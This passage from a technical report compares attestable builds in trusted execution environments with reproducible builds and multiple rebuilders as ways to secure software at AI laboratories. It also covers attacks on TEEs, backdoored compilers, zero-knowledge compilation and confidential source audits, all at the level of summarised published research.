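Kettle's developers therefore make the image itself reproducible. They compile it with StageX, a toolchain built up from source, and publish the instructions. Anyone can rebuild the image, calculate its measurement and compare the result with the announced value. The image doesn't depend on the project being compiled, so one reproducible image per release is enough for all the programs that Kettle builds, including those whose own builds aren't reproducible.

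Hugenroth and colleagues also recommend using reproducible builds for the first image, starting from as little code as possible, but they haven't done this for their prototype. TEE Compile, an earlier system that Automata Network developed and described on AWS's community site, has the same gap. According to Arko and Asad, Automata doesn't specify how a user can get a trustworthy measurement.

### PyTorch and CUDA are still untested

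Neither paper reports building a CUDA program or anything as large as PyTorch. The largest program tested, Clang, compiled in about an hour on 16 virtual processors. The earlier cost estimate for a PyTorch wheel was based on six hours on 32.

If the measured overhead applied to PyTorch, a six-hour build would take about 50 minutes longer, or 3 hours 43 minutes longer with gVisor. At $2 an hour, that would add $1.70 to $7.50 per build. Making the CUDA build reproducible might cost $150,000 in engineering time, so the saving could be large. The random names that `nvcc` generates wouldn't matter, because attestable builds don't require comparing two builds.

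Several things could still go wrong:

- *Memory.* The largest TEE in the tests had 64 GiB, and the files had to fit in memory too. The PyTorch estimate assumed a machine with 128 GB. Confidential virtual machines such as Kettle's can have a disk, which should help.
- *Undeclared inputs.* Kettle needs a list of every dependency and its hash. Rust's tools generate one automatically, but for PyTorch's C++ code somebody would have to write much of it by hand. Chainguard's build included OpenBLAS by accident, and an incomplete list could miss a library like that.
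- *Closed tools.* The image would have to contain NVIDIA's compilers. A user could confirm which version of `ptxas` the build used, but not what `ptxas` does.

None of this looks impossible. Compiling CUDA code doesn't require a GPU, so an ordinary processor with a TEE is sufficient.

### Trusting a chip maker or several rebuilders

With rebuilding, users rely on the rebuilders being separate and honest. With an attestable build, they rely on the chip maker, its firmware and the absence of a working attack on the TEE. The table compares a rule that requires three of five rebuilders with a single attestable build:

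| What happens | Three of five rebuilders | One attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| Malware infects one build machine's operating system | The other hashes expose it | The TEE keeps it out of the build |
| Three rebuilders collude | A bad file passes | No effect |
| A thief extracts an accepted chip's signing key | No effect | A bad file passes |
| The usual compiler has a backdoor | A bad file passes | A bad file passes |
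| The build gives a different file each time | A good file fails | A good file passes |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has a secret method for breaking the TEE. A single attestable build then has a 5% chance of failing, compared with a total risk of about 1.1% for three of five rebuilders in the earlier example, most of it from a shared failure. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a laboratory may consider the chip much more secure than this. But disagreement among rebuilders is evidence of an attack, while a forged hardware report looks just like a genuine one.

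If the laboratory already relies on the same type of chip to release its weight key, using the chip for builds as well adds less risk than the 5% suggests. Anyone who can forge that chip's reports may be able to get the key directly, without tampering with a build. Using it for builds still adds some risk, because a backdoored program can stay in use long after the laboratory has replaced the faulty chips.

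Hugenroth and colleagues propose combining attestable and reproducible builds. Three TEEs from different manufacturers compile the same program, and users accept it only if all three reports contain the same artifact hash. An attacker must defeat all three TEEs to get a bad file accepted. If the attacker has an independent 5% chance of defeating each one, the chance of defeating all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. However, the program has to build reproducibly, and attestable builds were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

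Hardware reports could also make the rebuilders' statements more reliable. QuorumOS can't verify that the people who sign a release have compiled it. If each rebuilder worked in a TEE, a key service could check that a compilation took place and identify the hardware and firmware used. It could then reject five rebuilders who all use the same flawed processor.

### Attacks on TEEs, and the replies

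Researchers have found ways to undermine the properties that attestable builds need. BadRAM, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, let an attacker run one image while presenting the report of another. It normally required physical access, but an unlocked setting on some memory modules let the host carry it out remotely. AMD fixed the vulnerability with new firmware. Two other attacks, WeSee and Heckler, interfered with protected virtual machines by sending them false signals. Linux developers fixed the vulnerabilities behind both.

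Hugenroth and colleagues give three reasons why such flaws are tolerable:

- Attacks that only read a TEE's memory don't matter if the source is public.
- An attacker who wants to alter a build has to act while it is running, which is harder than copying data whenever the opportunity arises.
- The report includes the firmware version. Once a flaw becomes known, users can reject artifacts from vulnerable machines, and developers can find them in the transparency log and rebuild them.

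The second argument doesn't apply to an attacker who has the chip's signing key, because they can forge a report for a build that never took place. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted such keys from current hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine.

If a key is stolen, Hugenroth and colleagues propose revoking everything that came from that type of chip and rebuilding on newer hardware. This works only after someone discovers the theft, which an intelligence agency would try to keep secret. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from their threat model.

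Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat should host the machine, for example a cloud provider whose data centres are hard to enter. This would at least keep an AI laboratory's own staff away from the chip that attests to its builds.

Rebuilding after a revocation is easier if the program is reproducible. The new build then has the same measurement as the old one, and the developers only have to replace the report. Otherwise, Imamura notes, the measurement can change, and the company then has to install the new version on every server.

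### A backdoored compiler defeats both methods

If a compiler contains a backdoor of the kind Thompson described, the TEE still runs it, and the chip signs an accurate report about a backdoored program. But the measurement or the provenance identifies the compiler, so investigators can later find every program it produced.

Detecting the backdoor still requires diverse double-compiling or a bootstrappable toolchain. Kettle uses a bootstrappable toolchain, StageX, for its image, but each project can use its own compiler, which Kettle only identifies by its hash.

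The same problem affects libraries. In December 2025, *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, 2025) announced that the build service garnix had produced what might be the first Nix build with hardware evidence. On the NixOS forum, one user replied that evidence about a single build still depends on assumptions about where its inputs came from. The user wanted to link the evidence for all the steps, so that a program's report would lead to the reports for its dependencies.

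### Proving a compilation with mathematics

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* could remove the need to trust a chip maker. It runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that it followed every instruction correctly. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) describes running a C compiler in such a machine. The proof links the hash of the source, the identity of the compiler and the output.

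They used ChibiCC, an educational compiler of about 10,000 lines, on 200 randomly generated programs and on 52 source files from two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and libsodium. They chose the library files by hand because ChibiCC supports only part of the C language. The table gives medians, with the maximum in brackets where it differs greatly:

| | Random programs | OpenSSL | libsodium |
|---|---|---|---|
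| Number of files | 200 | 31 | 21 |
| Source size | 2.4 KB (83 KB) | 1.9 KB (8.6 KB) | 1.2 KB (20 KB) |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s (979 s) | 81 s | 82 s |
| Checking the proof | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Size of the proof file | 2.8 MB (114 MB) | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |

All the proofs were valid, and the checks caught every attempt to substitute the compiler, change the source, alter the output or reuse an old proof.

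The method is far too slow for large software. Generating the proof took roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary compilation for the random programs, and even longer for the library files. At that rate, a six-hour PyTorch build would take almost seven years on the same machine. The prototype also handles only one file at a time and stops at assembly code, before the assembler and linker produce a finished program.

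Even checking a proof took thousands of times longer than compiling the file. Ron and Monperrus want to spare users from repeating the build, but anyone with the source and this compiler could repeat it in a few milliseconds. Checking time grows only slowly with the size of the source, so checking could become worthwhile for larger programs if generating the proofs took far less computation. A proof would still not show whether the compiler had a backdoor.

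### Auditing source that nobody outside may read

An attestable build of private software tells an outsider which source hash it came from, but a hash doesn't show whether the source contains a backdoor. Imamura, who works at Acompany, a Japanese company with a confidential-computing laboratory, proposes running an automatic audit inside a TEE as well. The outsider then gets two certificates:

- The *build certificate* connects the hash of the source and the hash of the build settings to the artifact's measurement.
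- The *audit certificate* connects the same two hashes to the results of the audit, and names the tests and their settings.

The outsider checks that the hashes in both certificates match, and that the server running the program reports the same measurement as the build certificate. They learn the results of the audit without seeing the source or the compiled program. But the builder and the auditing program must be open to inspection, or the developer could write an auditing program that approves everything.

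The audit could include a scan for common mistakes, tests with random inputs, a review by an AI model or a check of a formal proof. A laboratory might use the audit to show a government that its private inference server had passed an agreed set of tests.

The value of a pass depends on the tests. A scanner that looks for careless programming would probably miss a backdoor that a skilled attacker disguised as normal code. The developer can also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the outsider to specify the tests and settings in advance.

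The prototype covers only a small part of this. It runs the tool Bandit inside Intel's SGX to check a Python script for common security problems, and issues an audit certificate for the result. Imamura hasn't yet connected it to an attestable build.
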